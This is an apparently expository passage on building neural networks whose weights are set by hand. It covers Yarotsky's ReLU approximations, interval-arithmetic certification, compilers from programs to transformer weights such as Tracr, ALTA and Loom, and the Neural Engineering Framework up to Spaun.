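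The approximation f_m divides the interval into 2^m equal parts and joins the points on the curve x² at the ends of each part with a straight line. On a part that runs from a to b, the line lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x), which is largest in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the squared width. Each part has width 2^(−m), so the error of f_m is at most 2^(−2m−2).

Going from f_(m−1) to f_m adds a new point in the middle of every part. At each new point the line drops by the old error, 2^(−2m), and at the old points it stays where it was. The correction is therefore a row of identical teeth, which is exactly g_m divided by 4^m. Starting from f₀(x) = x and making one correction after another gives

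f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m

For x = 0.3, the first three tooth values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so f₃ is 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 = 0.09375. The right answer is 0.09, so the error is 0.00375, just under the bound of 1/256.

Each step needs one layer of three neurons, two to compute the tooth and one to carry the running total. Ten steps use 30 neurons and bring the error below a quarter of a millionth. The resulting function has 1,024 linear pieces, so a network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 neurons to compute it, by Arora and colleagues' count.

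Multiplication follows from squaring. For x and y between 0 and 1,

xy = 2·[((x + y)/2)² − (x/2)² − (y/2)²]

so three copies of the squaring network can multiply two numbers. With ten steps each, the copies have 90 neurons between them and the product is accurate to about a millionth. If either input is zero, two of the squares cancel and the output is exactly zero. Larger inputs have to be scaled down first and the result scaled back up, which also scales up the error. Multiplying numbers up to 1,000 with the same accuracy takes ten more steps. A polynomial is a sum of products, so networks for polynomials consist of these parts: x³, for example, is the output of the squaring network multiplied by x.

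### Growth with the number of inputs

Yarotsky then extends the method to every function of d inputs between 0 and 1 whose values and derivatives up to order n never exceed 1 in size. The construction places a grid over the inputs and uses, at each grid point, the Taylor polynomial, which matches the function and its derivatives up to order n − 1 there. It multiplies each polynomial by a bump that is zero away from its grid point, and adds up the results. With a grid spacing of h, the polynomials miss the function by an amount proportional to hⁿ. An error of ε therefore needs a spacing of about ε^(1/n), which means about ε^(−d/n) grid points. The multiplications add a logarithm, and the total number of weights is at most

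c·ε^(−d/n)·(ln(1/ε) + 1)

where c depends on d and n but not on the function or the error.

For n = 2 and an error of 0.01, the formula gives a size of 56 times c with one input, 560 times c with two, and 56 billion times c with ten. Halving the error with ten inputs multiplies the size by more than 32. Greater smoothness reduces the size a great deal. With n = 10 and an error of 0.01, ten inputs need only 560 times c, although c also changes.

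A cleverer construction could not avoid this growth entirely. Yarotsky shows that a fixed arrangement of neurons that can represent every function in the class needs at least about ε^(−d/(2n)) weights, which is 100,000 in the ten-input case, again up to a constant. This bound applies to the class as a whole, but a function that someone can write down is often much easier to represent than the worst one in the class. For example, the average of the squares of ten inputs belongs to the same class, and ten copies of the three-step squaring network compute it with 90 neurons and an error below 0.004. People who construct networks from formulas will therefore often need much smaller networks than the general law suggests, as long as they use the structure of the formula.

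*Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) constructs networks of width N and depth L with an error proportional to (N²L² log N)^(−n/d), and proves that no ReLU network of the same width and depth with weights of moderate size can do better for the whole class of smooth functions. Width and depth affect this error almost equally, but the number of weights is about N²L, so a deep, narrow network reaches the same error with fewer weights.

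In exchange, its weights must be very precise. Telling the functions in the class apart with accuracy ε takes about ε^(−d/n) bits of information, or ten billion in the ten-input case, and the weights must store all of them. The table's figures are for an error of 0.01 and leave out constants, so they give only rough proportions.

| Width | Depth | Weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,600 | 660,000 | 15,000 |
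| 1,000 | 38 | 38 million | 260 |
| 31,000 | 1 | 970 million | 10 |

Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so the deep, narrow network in the first row is only theoretical. Some earlier constructions also needed weights that grew exponentially with depth. Nagler keeps every weight below a fixed size, but this does not reduce the number of digits each weight needs.

Depth helps more with analytic functions, such as the exponential and the sine, which equal their Taylor series near every point. *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Lai, Sun and Wang, 2026) shows that the error for these functions can fall exponentially with depth, as it does for x². It also proves that, over the whole class, the error cannot fall faster than about N^(−2L).

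Limits on the size of the weights matter even more when the activation function is smooth. *Analytic Regularity and Approximation Limits of Coefficient-Constrained Shallow Networks* (Attali, 2026) shows that a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, an analytic activation function and bounded weights cannot beat the best polynomial of degree m by more than an exponentially small amount. The best polynomial approximates |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 with an error of about 0.28/m, so a thousand such neurons would have an error of nearly 0.0003, while two ReLU neurons are exact. Large weights avoid this limit. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU, and replacing ReLU(x) with softplus(kx)/k in the |x| network gives an error of at most 1.4/k. With k = 10,000, two softplus neurons have a smaller error than the thousand neurons with bounded weights.

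### Networks that interval arithmetic can check

Anyone who has the weights but not the derivation needs another way to bound the output. The simplest is interval arithmetic, which researchers also use on trained networks. It replaces each input with a range and calculates a range for every neuron in turn. If a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 3 and 5, then a + b lies between 4 and 7. ReLU replaces any negative endpoint with zero. One pass through the network covers every input in the starting range.

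Interval arithmetic gives bounds that always contain the true output, but they can be very loose because the calculation ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. For example, the integer threshold ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) always equals 1 for t between 5 and 9. Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(t + 1) between 6 and 10 and ReLU(t) between 5 and 9, so it can only place their difference between −3 and 5. It therefore cannot prove that the network is exactly right.

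A different network for the same function fixes the problem:

1[t ≥ 0] = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(t + 1))

For t between 5 and 9, the inner ReLU's output lies between 6 and 10, so the outer ReLU's input is negative and its output is zero. Interval arithmetic now gives exactly 1, but the network needs one more layer.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded domain, and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose output range can be computed accurately with interval arithmetic. For any box of inputs in the domain, the computed range has ends within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. A box can be a single point, so the theorem includes the ordinary result that networks can approximate any continuous function. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020)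 extends the theorem from ReLU to almost any activation function used in practice.

A network that interval arithmetic can bound tightly may need many more neurons, as the two networks for x² show. For inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, x² lies between 0.16 and 0.36. Interval arithmetic on the three-step network of composed teeth gives a range from about −0.1 to 0.74. Adding a fourth step makes the network more accurate but raises the upper end to 0.81. A network with a single hidden layer can compute the same f₃ by adding one neuron at each bend. All of its weights are positive because x² gets steadily steeper, so every neuron reaches its lowest and highest values at the same two inputs as the whole function. Interval arithmetic then gives 0.1625 to 0.3625, which is f₃'s true range. Matching three steps takes eight neurons in this network, against nine in the deep one, but matching ten steps takes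 1,024, against 30. Someone who has Yarotsky's derivation can use the 30-neuron network instead, because the derivation already proves its error bound.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* proves, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, that no efficient general method can make networks easy to check in this way. If a fast method could turn any network into a close copy on which interval arithmetic was tight, then running interval arithmetic on the copy, which is also fast, would give the approximate output range of the original. Finding that range is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A more sophisticated way of tracking ranges does not help, because the same argument applies to any method fast enough to be useful.

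## Compiling programs into transformer weights

Gates, tables and thresholds combine numbers already in one place. A transformer spreads its input over many positions, so a program inside it also has to move information between them. Compilers such as Tracr automatically compute the attention weights that move this information, as well as the feed-forward weights.

The transformer holds a list of numbers, called coordinates, for each position, and the compiler gives each variable in the program its own coordinates. A numerical variable takes one coordinate. A variable with a few possible values, such as a letter, takes one coordinate per value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the rest. Attention heads copy or average variables from other positions, and feed-forward layers compute new variables from those at the same position. Each layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing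 the list, so later layers can still use the results of earlier ones.

### A RASP program in Tracr

RASP, Weiss and colleagues' programming language for transformers, has one kind of operation for each kind of layer. The main example in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a three-line RASP program that computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are x.

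| Program line | Result for the text "x a c x" | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| is_x = (tokens == "x") | 1, 0, 0, 1 | a feed-forward layer |
| prevs = select(indices, indices, <=) | each position selects itself and all earlier ones | the query and key weights of an attention head |
| frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x) | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | the value and output weights of the same head |

Tracr first builds a graph of which operations depend on which. It then lists every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the user fixes the alphabet and the maximum length in advance. It turns each operation into a block of weights, using a library of hand-designed blocks. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its coordinates and writes out the weight matrices. For this program, each position gets 14 numbers: 12 for the input and some constants, one for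 is_x and one for frac_prevs.

The attention head must give equal attention to the selected positions and none to the others. At the letter c, the first three letters score 1 and the last scores 0. Tracr multiplies all scores by 100 before the softmax, so the first three letters each get almost exactly a third of the attention. The head then averages their is_x values, 1, 0 and 0, to get 1/3.

A RASP program sometimes selects no positions, but the attention weights of a head always sum to one. Tracr therefore puts a special marker at the start of every input and gives it a score of ½. This score is lower than that of any selected position and higher than that of any unselected one, so the marker receives the attention only when no position is selected.

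The marker can also be used to count the positions a head selects. If the marker scores 1, like the selected positions, and has value 1 while every other position has value 0, then a head that selects w other positions outputs 1/(1 + w). A feed-forward layer can convert this output to w because only finitely many values can occur. Lindner and colleagues use this to sort numbers. For the list 7, 2, 5, the network counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and gets 2, 0 and 1, which are their positions in sorted order, counting from 0. A second head moves the numbers to those positions. Two equal numbers would get the same position, so the program requires distinct numbers.

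Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability tools on networks whose workings they already knew, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still uses it for the same purpose. Tracr's networks are wasteful because every variable keeps its coordinates through all the layers, even if the program uses it only once. A function of two many-valued variables also becomes a table with an entry for every pair of values, so two variables with 1,000 values each need a million entries.

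### Loops in ALTA

A Tracr network runs through its layers once, which limits how many steps a program can take. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that produces one attention layer and one feed-forward block, which the transformer applies repeatedly with the same weights. This lets the program loop, and the program can also include a stopping condition.

One of their programs finds whether a row of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Every position starts with its bit as its "parity", and only the first position is marked as done. Each round updates the positions that are not done but whose left neighbour is. Such a position flips its parity if the neighbour's parity is 1, and is marked as done either way. For the input 1, 0, 1, the first round changes the parities to 1, 1, 1 and the second to 1, 1, 0. The last parity is 0, so the number of ones is even.

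ALTA turns the feed-forward part of a program into rules, with one neuron per rule. One rule sets a position's parity to 0 when the position is not done, its neighbour is done and both parities are 1. The neuron for this rule works like one row of a stored table, with a weight of 1 on each of the four matching coordinates and a bias of −3. Its output weights subtract 1 from the coordinate for "parity is 1" and add 1 to the coordinate for "parity is 0". The whole program needs seven such rules.

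Using rules instead of full tables greatly reduces the number of neurons a compiled network needs. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program for SCAN, a benchmark in which commands such as "jump twice" must be translated into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden neurons. The tradeoff is time, since the longest commands take up to 512 layers.

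For programs whose variables all have finitely many values, Shaw and colleagues show that the feed-forward weights carry out the rules exactly. A neuron outputs 1 when its rule applies and 0 otherwise, and the compiler allows at most one applicable rule per variable, so updates never conflict. They claim only that the whole network matches the program up to numerical approximation, because softmax outputs are never exactly zero. They tested a compiled adder on samples of numbers with 1 to 50 digits, and it got every sum right.

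### A processor with fixed weights

Tracr and ALTA produce new weights for every program. The weights can also stay fixed and act as a processor, with the program as part of the input. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues constructed such a network in 2023, a looped transformer that takes its own output as its next input and executes one instruction per pass. Every instruction subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a given line if the result is zero or negative. With unlimited memory, this type of instruction is enough to compute anything a computer can. For example, a program can add 3 to 4 by subtracting 3 from an empty cell, which leaves −3, and then subtracting −3 from 4.

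Turkcan (2026) counts ten layers in this design: one to fetch the instruction, two to read the numbers, three to subtract, one to write the result and three to handle the jump. Turkcan's own design, *Loom*, published in April 2026, executes 22 different instructions with eight layers. Its default version has 4.7 million weights, of which 99.9% are zero, and the others take only 27 distinct values. The input has 1,024 positions: 32 for intermediate results, 64 for memory and 928 for the program's instructions.

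To add the contents of two memory cells, Loom works as follows.

1. Layer 1 fetches the instruction. Addresses are rows of ten numbers, each 1 or −1, so the dot product of an address with itself is 10 and with any other address at most 8. Attention can therefore find the position whose address matches the program counter (the address of the current instruction).
2. Layer 2 reads the two numbers and rewrites the task as a subtraction, so that 4 + 3 becomes 4 − (−3). Other instructions get the same treatment: increasing a number by one means subtracting −1, and copying it means subtracting 0.
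3. Layer 3 looks up memory cells whose addresses are themselves in memory, for the instructions that need this. It also restores the two numbers' bits to exactly 1 or −1.
4. Layer 4 subtracts.
5. Layer 5 writes the result to memory.
6. Layers 6 and 7 choose the next instruction.
7. Layer 8 removes small errors from the memory and the program counter.

Loom needs only one arithmetic layer because every instruction passes through the same subtraction.

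### Subtraction with six ReLUs

Layer 4 computes every bit of a − b at the same time, with six ReLUs per bit. For the bit with place value P (1, 2, 4 and so on), take a and b, keep only that bit and the ones below it, and let D be the difference between what remains. The six ReLUs form three pairs:

S = [ReLU(D + P + 1) − ReLU(D + P)] + [ReLU(−D) − ReLU(−D − 1)] + [ReLU(D − P + 1) − ReLU(D − P)]

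S is always 1 or 2, and the bit of the answer is S − 1. (Loom writes bits as 1 and −1, so it computes 2S − 3 instead.)

Computers usually represent negative numbers in two's complement, where the first bit has a negative place value. With three bits, the place values are −4, 2 and 1, so 1 is 001, 3 is 011, and 1 − 3 = −2 is 110. P is always positive.

| P | What remains of 1 | What remains of 3 | D | The three pairs | Bit |
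|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 + 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 + 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

Turkcan's proof uses the threshold ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t), which for any integer t is 1 if t ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Each pair of ReLUs has this form. The first pair equals 1 when D ≥ −P, the second when D ≤ −1, and the third when D ≥ P. S is therefore 2 if −P ≤ D ≤ −1 or D ≥ P, and 1 otherwise.

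The right answer has a 1 in exactly these cases. Dropping the higher bits of a and b changes a − b by a multiple of 2P, which leaves the bit with place value P unchanged. If D is negative, adding 2P brings it into the range from 0 to 2P − 1, also without changing that bit. In that range, the bit is 1 exactly when the number is at least P. The bit is therefore 1 when D ≥ P, or when D is negative and D + 2P ≥ P, which means −P ≤ D < 0.

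The proof works for any number of bits, and Turkcan also ran the eight-bit version on all 65,536 pairs of inputs. It assumes that the earlier layers deliver bits that are exactly 1 or −1. The proof also covers subtraction in two's complement, which wraps around when a result is too large. Eight-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so 100 + 100 gives −56 instead of 200, even when the layer meets its specification.

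### An interpreter that writes down its history

Loom overwrites its memory at each step, but a language model can only add tokens (short pieces of text) to what it has already produced. In March 2026, the company Percepta announced a transformer that executes programs within this restriction. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes it as an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language into which C can be compiled. The network has seven layers that operate on lists of 36 numbers, and it produces at most five tokens per instruction. These tokens record each change to the machine's state, and the network uses attention to reconstruct the current state from them.

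To read memory cell i, a head has to find the record for that address. Each record for address j has the key (2j, −j²), and the query is (i, 1). Their dot product is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is largest when j = i. For i = 3, the addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. Since the keys have only two entries, they are points in a plane, and a geometric search can find the best one without comparing them all. The time per lookup then grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. Other heads keep running totals. If a program has changed the height of its stack by +1, +1 and −1, attention averages the changes to 1/3, and multiplying by the number of changes gives the current height, 1.

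But two records for the same cell have the same key, and in Tzamos's construction the head averages the values of tied keys. A program that stores 5 in a cell and later replaces it with 9 would read 7. The interpreter must break such ties in favour of the newer record, perhaps with a small bonus for later positions, but Tzamos does not explain how.

### What the proofs and tests cover

Turkcan ran 111 tests on Loom as a whole, and it passed them all: 42 of single instructions, 19 of instructions whose parts might interfere with each other, and 50 of complete C programs that run for up to 1,000 steps. Turkcan also wrote an ordinary interpreter for the same instructions, which gave identical results on every program tested. This is good evidence that the weights are right in common cases. The published proof covers only the subtraction in one of the eight layers, although Turkcan suggests that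 layers like these could enforce pedestrian safety zones with "provably correct" reasoning.

Some instructions have no correct result to prove for certain inputs. Loom's FIND instruction searches memory for a value and returns its address, which works only if the value occurs exactly once. If it occurs in cells 4 and 6, attention averages the two addresses, and the bit in which they differ comes out as 0 instead of 1 or −1. The compiler assumes that the values are unique without checking. Array indices have a similar problem. In a version with 64 memory cells, an index of 70 leads to a position that holds an instruction instead of data.

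ALTA handles this better during development, because its interpreter stops with an error if a program uses the result of a failed lookup. This catches the mistake only if the programmer runs the relevant input in the interpreter, because the compiled network gives no such error.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) removes the undefined cases from the attention itself. Queries and keys consist of 1s and −1s, and each query reads only the latest key that matches it exactly. If no key matches, the result is zero. Brösamle proves that for any word-RAM (a mathematical model of an ordinary computer with registers and memory), there is a transformer of this kind that produces the same output whenever the word-RAM halts. The proof assumes floating-point arithmetic, so it accounts for rounding. It is much stronger than the proofs for ALTA and Loom because it covers an entire machine,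 but it would not reveal a mistake in software that generates the weights.

Tracr, ALTA and Loom were published without a correctness proof for the whole compiler. Expert review alone is a weak substitute for such a proof. Lindner and colleagues, for example, thank a reader of the forum LessWrong for finding a mistake in an earlier draft of their method for combining two selections.

Loom may be the easiest of the three to prove correct, because its weights are the same for every program. A proof that one pass always turns a correctly encoded state into the correct next state could be applied repeatedly to cover every program for any number of steps, apart from cases such as a failed FIND. Part of this proof could be done by brute force. At about 10 milliseconds per step, Loom would take 11 minutes to run an instruction that reads two numbers on all 65,536 pairs. It would be harder to show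 that the rest of the memory never affects the result, since attention compares every position. Users who write in C would also need a proof that Loom's C compiler, which is a separate program, is correct.

### Checking the program instead of the weights

Even a correct compiler would reproduce a mistake in the program it translates. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) checks programs written in C-RASP, a variant of RASP built around counting. One example program decides whether square brackets are balanced. It counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and reports a violation wherever there are more closing ones. A text is balanced if it has no violations and the two totals are equal. The program rejects "][", even though the totals are equal, because the first bracket causes a violation.

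Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for control systems, where each count becomes a variable that changes with every incoming symbol. Kind 2, an existing tool, then tries to prove a property for inputs of every length. It can prove that two programs accept the same texts, that one accepts only texts the other accepts, or that a program accepts no texts. If the property is false, Kind 2 can produce a text that is a counterexample.

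The researchers combined this with a search for small programs. From examples alone, the search found a bracket program that was right on 99.5% of new texts. When they had a correct program to compare with, they added each counterexample from Kind 2 to the examples and searched again. After 21 rounds, the search found a program that provably accepts exactly the balanced texts. The same procedure succeeded for 15 of 18 languages within 300 seconds, and the proofs and counterexamples took 10 to 91 seconds per language.

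No method can answer every question of this kind, because the general problem is undecidable. C-RASP also cannot express some simple programs, including the parity program that ALTA compiles. The proofs are about the source program, so they apply to a compiled network only if the compiler translated the program correctly.

### Memory, program length and speed

The machines are small. Loom comes in three sizes, all with eight-bit integers:

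| Positions | Memory cells | Instructions | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 160 | 320 | 7.4 MB |
| 1,024 | 64 | 928 | 16 MB |
| 2,048 | 224 | 1,792 | 29 MB |

Memory could not grow much further without wider integers, because an eight-bit number can distinguish only 256 addresses. A Sudoku solver fits into the smallest version of Loom, at 284 instructions, only because Loom has an instruction that writes to a computed address. Without that instruction, the solver takes 1,085 instructions and needs the largest version.

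Loom executes about 100 instructions per second on a gaming graphics card. A game of Snake needs 84 instructions for each move, so the game advances slightly more than once a second. A simple 3D shooter needs about 500 for each update, which takes about five seconds. On a programmable chip, where Turkcan replaced the softmax with a search for the highest scores, each instruction took 0.3 seconds.

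Percepta's interpreter is faster, generating more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, or at least 6,000 instructions per second. Tzamos reports that it solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes, and asserts that it will execute any correct solver correctly. The announcement included no proof, code or weights. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes how a software architect and an AI system rebuilt the idea in a day and a half. Their version has 12 instructions and 964 weights, and it matched an ordinary interpreter on every test program. This supports the design but cannot rule out mistakes in Percepta's weights, which have to handle a much larger set of instructions.

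## Solving for weights by least squares in the Neural Engineering Framework

The compiled transformers depend on values that are exactly or very nearly 0, 1 or −1, but neurons in a brain are much less precise. In 2003, Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson published the Neural Engineering Framework, a method for building working models from such neurons. Its three principles are that a population of neurons represents a variable, connections from one population to another compute a function of that variable, and connections from a population back to itself make the variable follow a differential equation. The University of Waterloo's *Neural Engineering Framework* describes the resulting weights as "analytically determined", but they come from least squares, which keeps the average error small without limiting the largest error.

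### Encoders, decoders and weights

Models built with the framework usually consist of spiking neurons, which send brief pulses instead of numbers. In the most common type, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, an input current raises a voltage, which also leaks away over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, resets the voltage to zero and pauses for about two milliseconds. A steady current produces a steady firing rate, and the curve G relates the two. Engineers can therefore compute weights as if G were an ordinary activation function.

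The firing rate of neuron i when the population represents x is called its tuning curve:

aᵢ(x) = G(αᵢ eᵢ·x + βᵢ)

The encoder eᵢ sets which direction of x the neuron responds to, αᵢ is a gain, and βᵢ is a bias. If x is a single number, the encoder is 1 or −1, so the neuron fires faster either as x rises or as x falls. Modellers usually pick these values at random within biological limits and then leave them fixed.

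To read a function f(x) from the population, each rate is multiplied by a number called a decoder, and the products are added up. Least squares finds the decoders. Let A be a table of firing rates with one row for each of K sample values of x and one column for each neuron, and let y be the list of right answers f(x) at those samples. If every rate carries independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the best decoders are

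d = (AᵀA + Kσ²I)⁻¹Aᵀy

*Harnessing Neural Dynamics as a Computational Resource* (Stöckel, 2021) points out that this is the same convex problem as fitting the last layer of a network whose earlier weights are fixed. It is also ridge regression with λ = Kσ². The penalty is useful even though the samples have no error, because a large decoder would amplify its neuron's noise.

The weight from neuron j in one population to neuron i in the next is the product of a decoder and an encoder:

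wᵢⱼ = eᵢ dⱼ

The receiving neuron then applies its own gain and bias. If one population of 1,000 neurons passes a single number to another of the same size, there are a million weights between them, but each weight is the product of two numbers from a set of 2,000. Simulators use this factorization to save time, and anyone checking the network could too.

### Squaring a number with three neurons

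A small population shows what the equations do. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and use ReLU for G, which the University of Waterloo's *Representation in populations of neurons* suggests as a simple choice. The population has three neurons:

a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x), a₃ = ReLU(x + 1)

Without noise, and with the error averaged over the whole interval, the best decoders for x² are 7/6, 5/6 and −1/6. The output is then |x| − 1/6, which gives 0.33 instead of 0.25 at x = 0.5 and −0.17 instead of 0 at x = 0.

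With noise, the mean square error has two parts. Distortion is the error that remains when every neuron fires at exactly the expected rate. The noise part is σ² times the sum of the squared decoders. For σ = 0.1:

| Decoders | Distortion | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17, 0.83, −0.17 (noise ignored) | 0.0056 | 0.0208 | 0.0264 |
| 0.86, 0.74, −0.06 (noise included) | 0.0090 | 0.0128 | 0.0218 |

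Allowing for noise makes the curve fit worse but reduces the total error, because the decoders are smaller.

### The published minimal algorithm

*The NEF algorithm*, part of the documentation for Nengo, the framework's main software package, gives a complete implementation in a short Python program.

1. Create 50 neurons with random encoders, gains and biases. Each starts to fire at a random value of x and reaches between 25 and 75 spikes per second.
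2. Simulate every neuron for half a second at each of 100 values of x, and count the spikes.
3. Solve for the decoders of x².
4. Multiply these by the encoders of a second population of 40 neurons, which gives 2,000 weights.
5. Run the network for ten seconds with sin(t) as the input, and decode the output of the second population.

The program prints the output every half second. Four of these values are compared here with the square of the current input and with the square of the input 0.2 seconds earlier:

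| Time (s) | Current input squared | Earlier input squared | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 9.0 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The output is wrong by as much as 0.20 when measured against the current input, mostly because of delay. Each spike takes effect gradually, through a filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, and the signal passes through two such filters. When the output is measured against the earlier input to account for this delay, the largest error among the printed values is 0.07. A specification for this kind of network therefore has to state how much delay is allowed.

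### More neurons

Adding neurons reduces both the noise and the distortion in the error. With N neurons, each decoder is roughly proportional to 1/N, so the sum of the squared decoders, and the noise error with it, falls as 1/N. Distortion falls faster, at about 1/N² in simulations, so noise causes most of the error in all but very small populations. According to the lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, representing a number with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 to 1 takes about 100 neurons, while a computer needs seven bits.

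A notebook by Eliasmith measures how error changes with population size when the noise equals 10% of the highest firing rate. Beyond 64 neurons, each doubling of the population roughly halved the mean square error for polynomials up to degree six. The notebook predicts that computing x² with a mean square error of 0.001 takes about 249 neurons. A test population of that size did better, with a mean square error of 0.00047, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02.

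Yarotsky's network computes x² by composing tooth functions, using 30 neurons with an error below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. But its neurons must be nearly perfect, because each tooth function can double an error in its input, so an error of 0.1 could grow to 0.8 after three of them. The Neural Engineering Framework uses many more neurons because it assumes that each one is unreliable.

### Easy and difficult functions

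Some functions are much harder to decode than others. Eliasmith's notebook fits a formula to the errors for Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves on the interval from −1 to 1 that become wavier as the degree rises. For 64 neurons, the formula gives a mean square error of 0.4% of the polynomial's mean square for degree one, 2.5% for degree two, 9% for degree three and 47% for degree six. Stöckel shows a similar pattern for 20 neurons, with a typical error of 0.01 for x, 0.03 for 2x² − 1, 0.09 for a sine wave and 0.26 for a step-like function.

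Populations in which most neurons have broad tuning curves, rising steadily over much of the range, are poor at producing wavy functions. The decoders have to subtract large, nearly equal amounts from each other, which amplifies the noise. Populations of neurons that each respond only near one preferred value are better at wavy functions and worse at straight lines. A modeller can find out in advance which functions suit a population by computing the singular value decomposition of its firing-rate matrix A, which ranks the functions the population can produce by how strongly they show up in the firing rates.

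With several inputs, the functions that can be decoded also depend on which neurons receive which input. Suppose one population represents x, another represents y, and a modeller wants to decode the product xy from both. Any weighted sum of their outputs has the form g(x) + h(y). Its values at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) must have the same sum as its values at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because both sums equal g(1) + g(−1) + h(1) + h(−1). For the product, these sums are 2 and −2, so the error must be at least 1 at one of the four corners, however many neurons there are. The usual solution is a population whose neurons respond to combinations of x and y. Such populations have to be larger, since the number of possible terms grows quickly. With ten inputs there are 55 quadratic terms and 220 cubic ones.

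### Differential equations through feedback

The third principle makes use of the filters that delay the signal. If a filter has time constant τ, its output x changes according to

τ·dx/dt = −x + input

To make the variable follow dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is an outside signal, the modeller decodes τf(x, u) + x and feeds it back as the input. The −x and +x cancel, leaving dx/dt = f(x, u). For a linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where A and B are now the matrices of the equation, the feedback matrix is τA + I and the input matrix is τB.

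A simple memory has the equation dx/dt = u, so x stays constant whenever u is zero. Its feedback function is x. The derivation of this function is exact, but the decoders only approximate it. If they return 0.99x instead of x and τ is 0.1 seconds, then dx/dt = −0.1x when u is zero, and the memory loses almost 10% of its value every second.

### From an average to an error bound

The noise-free version of the three-neuron network has a root mean square error of 0.075, but its error is 0.167 at x = 0 and at both ends of the interval. Changing the decoders to 9/8, 7/8 and −1/8 gives |x| − 1/8, which is never wrong by more than 0.125 but has a higher root mean square error of 0.085. Least squares gives the original decoders because it minimises the average squared error, not the largest error.

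The average also depends on where the samples are. In Nengo's program, they run from −1 to 0.98 and leave out x = 1, which sin(t) reaches. Eliasmith's test of the 249 neurons added fresh noise but measured the error at the same 100 points used to compute the decoders. For variables with many dimensions, modellers often draw samples at random from a ball, and nearly all of them land far from its centre. In ten dimensions, the inner half of the radius contains about a thousandth of the volume, so 1,000 samples would include about one point there.

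A grid of samples can provide a worst-case bound if there is also a limit on how fast the error can change. Let h be the spacing of the grid, m the largest error at any grid point, and L the most that the error can change per unit of x. No input is more than h/2 from a grid point, so the error is at most

m + L·h/2

For the output |x| − 1/6, L is 1. On a grid of 101 points, h is 0.02 and m is 0.167, which proves that the error is at most 0.177 over the whole interval.

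The cost rises steeply with the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, an input can be as far as h√d/2 from the nearest grid point, so the grid has to be finer in every direction as well as covering more directions. To keep the extra term at 0.01 when L is 1 and each input runs from −1 to 1, the number of points is about (100√d)^d:

| Dimensions | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 20,000 |
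| 3 | 5.2 million |
| 10 | 10²⁵ |

A modeller can avoid this growth by building a function of many variables from functions of one or two variables, and bounding the error of each of these simpler functions.

Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons also cause difficulty because their firing rates have no maximum slope. With the constants in Nengo's program, a current just 0.1% above the firing threshold produces seven spikes per second. A modeller can use interval arithmetic instead of a slope bound. In one dimension, each rate only rises or only falls with x, so between two grid points it stays between its values at those points. Multiplying these ranges by the decoders and adding them up gives a finite bound.

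Even then, the bound applies only to steady firing rates. The running network's output also fluctuates with each spike, and these fluctuations need a separate bound. If the neurons have Gaussian noise, as the decoder equation assumes, no absolute bound is possible, since such noise can take any value. One could then prove only how likely a large error is.

### Spaun

The largest system built with the framework is Spaun, a model brain that looks at images through one simulated eye and writes its answers with a simulated arm. *Spaun* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2012) describes a version with 2.3 million spiking neurons and six tasks. A version published later that year had 2.5 million neurons and eight tasks, including copying digits, remembering lists, counting and completing patterns. *How to build a brain* (Eliasmith, 2023) describes its successor, Spaun 2.0, which has 6.3 million neurons,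 about 20 billion connections and 12 tasks. An image such as "A7" tells the model which task to do, and nobody adjusts the model between tasks.

Eliasmith calls the framework a compiler because it turns equations for lists of numbers into spiking neurons. Spaun's list memory is an example. The model compresses an image of 784 pixels to 50 numbers and converts these to a list that stands for the digit. It then combines that list with another that stands for the digit's position, using circular convolution:

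(a ⊛ b)ₖ = Σⱼ aⱼ bₖ₋ⱼ

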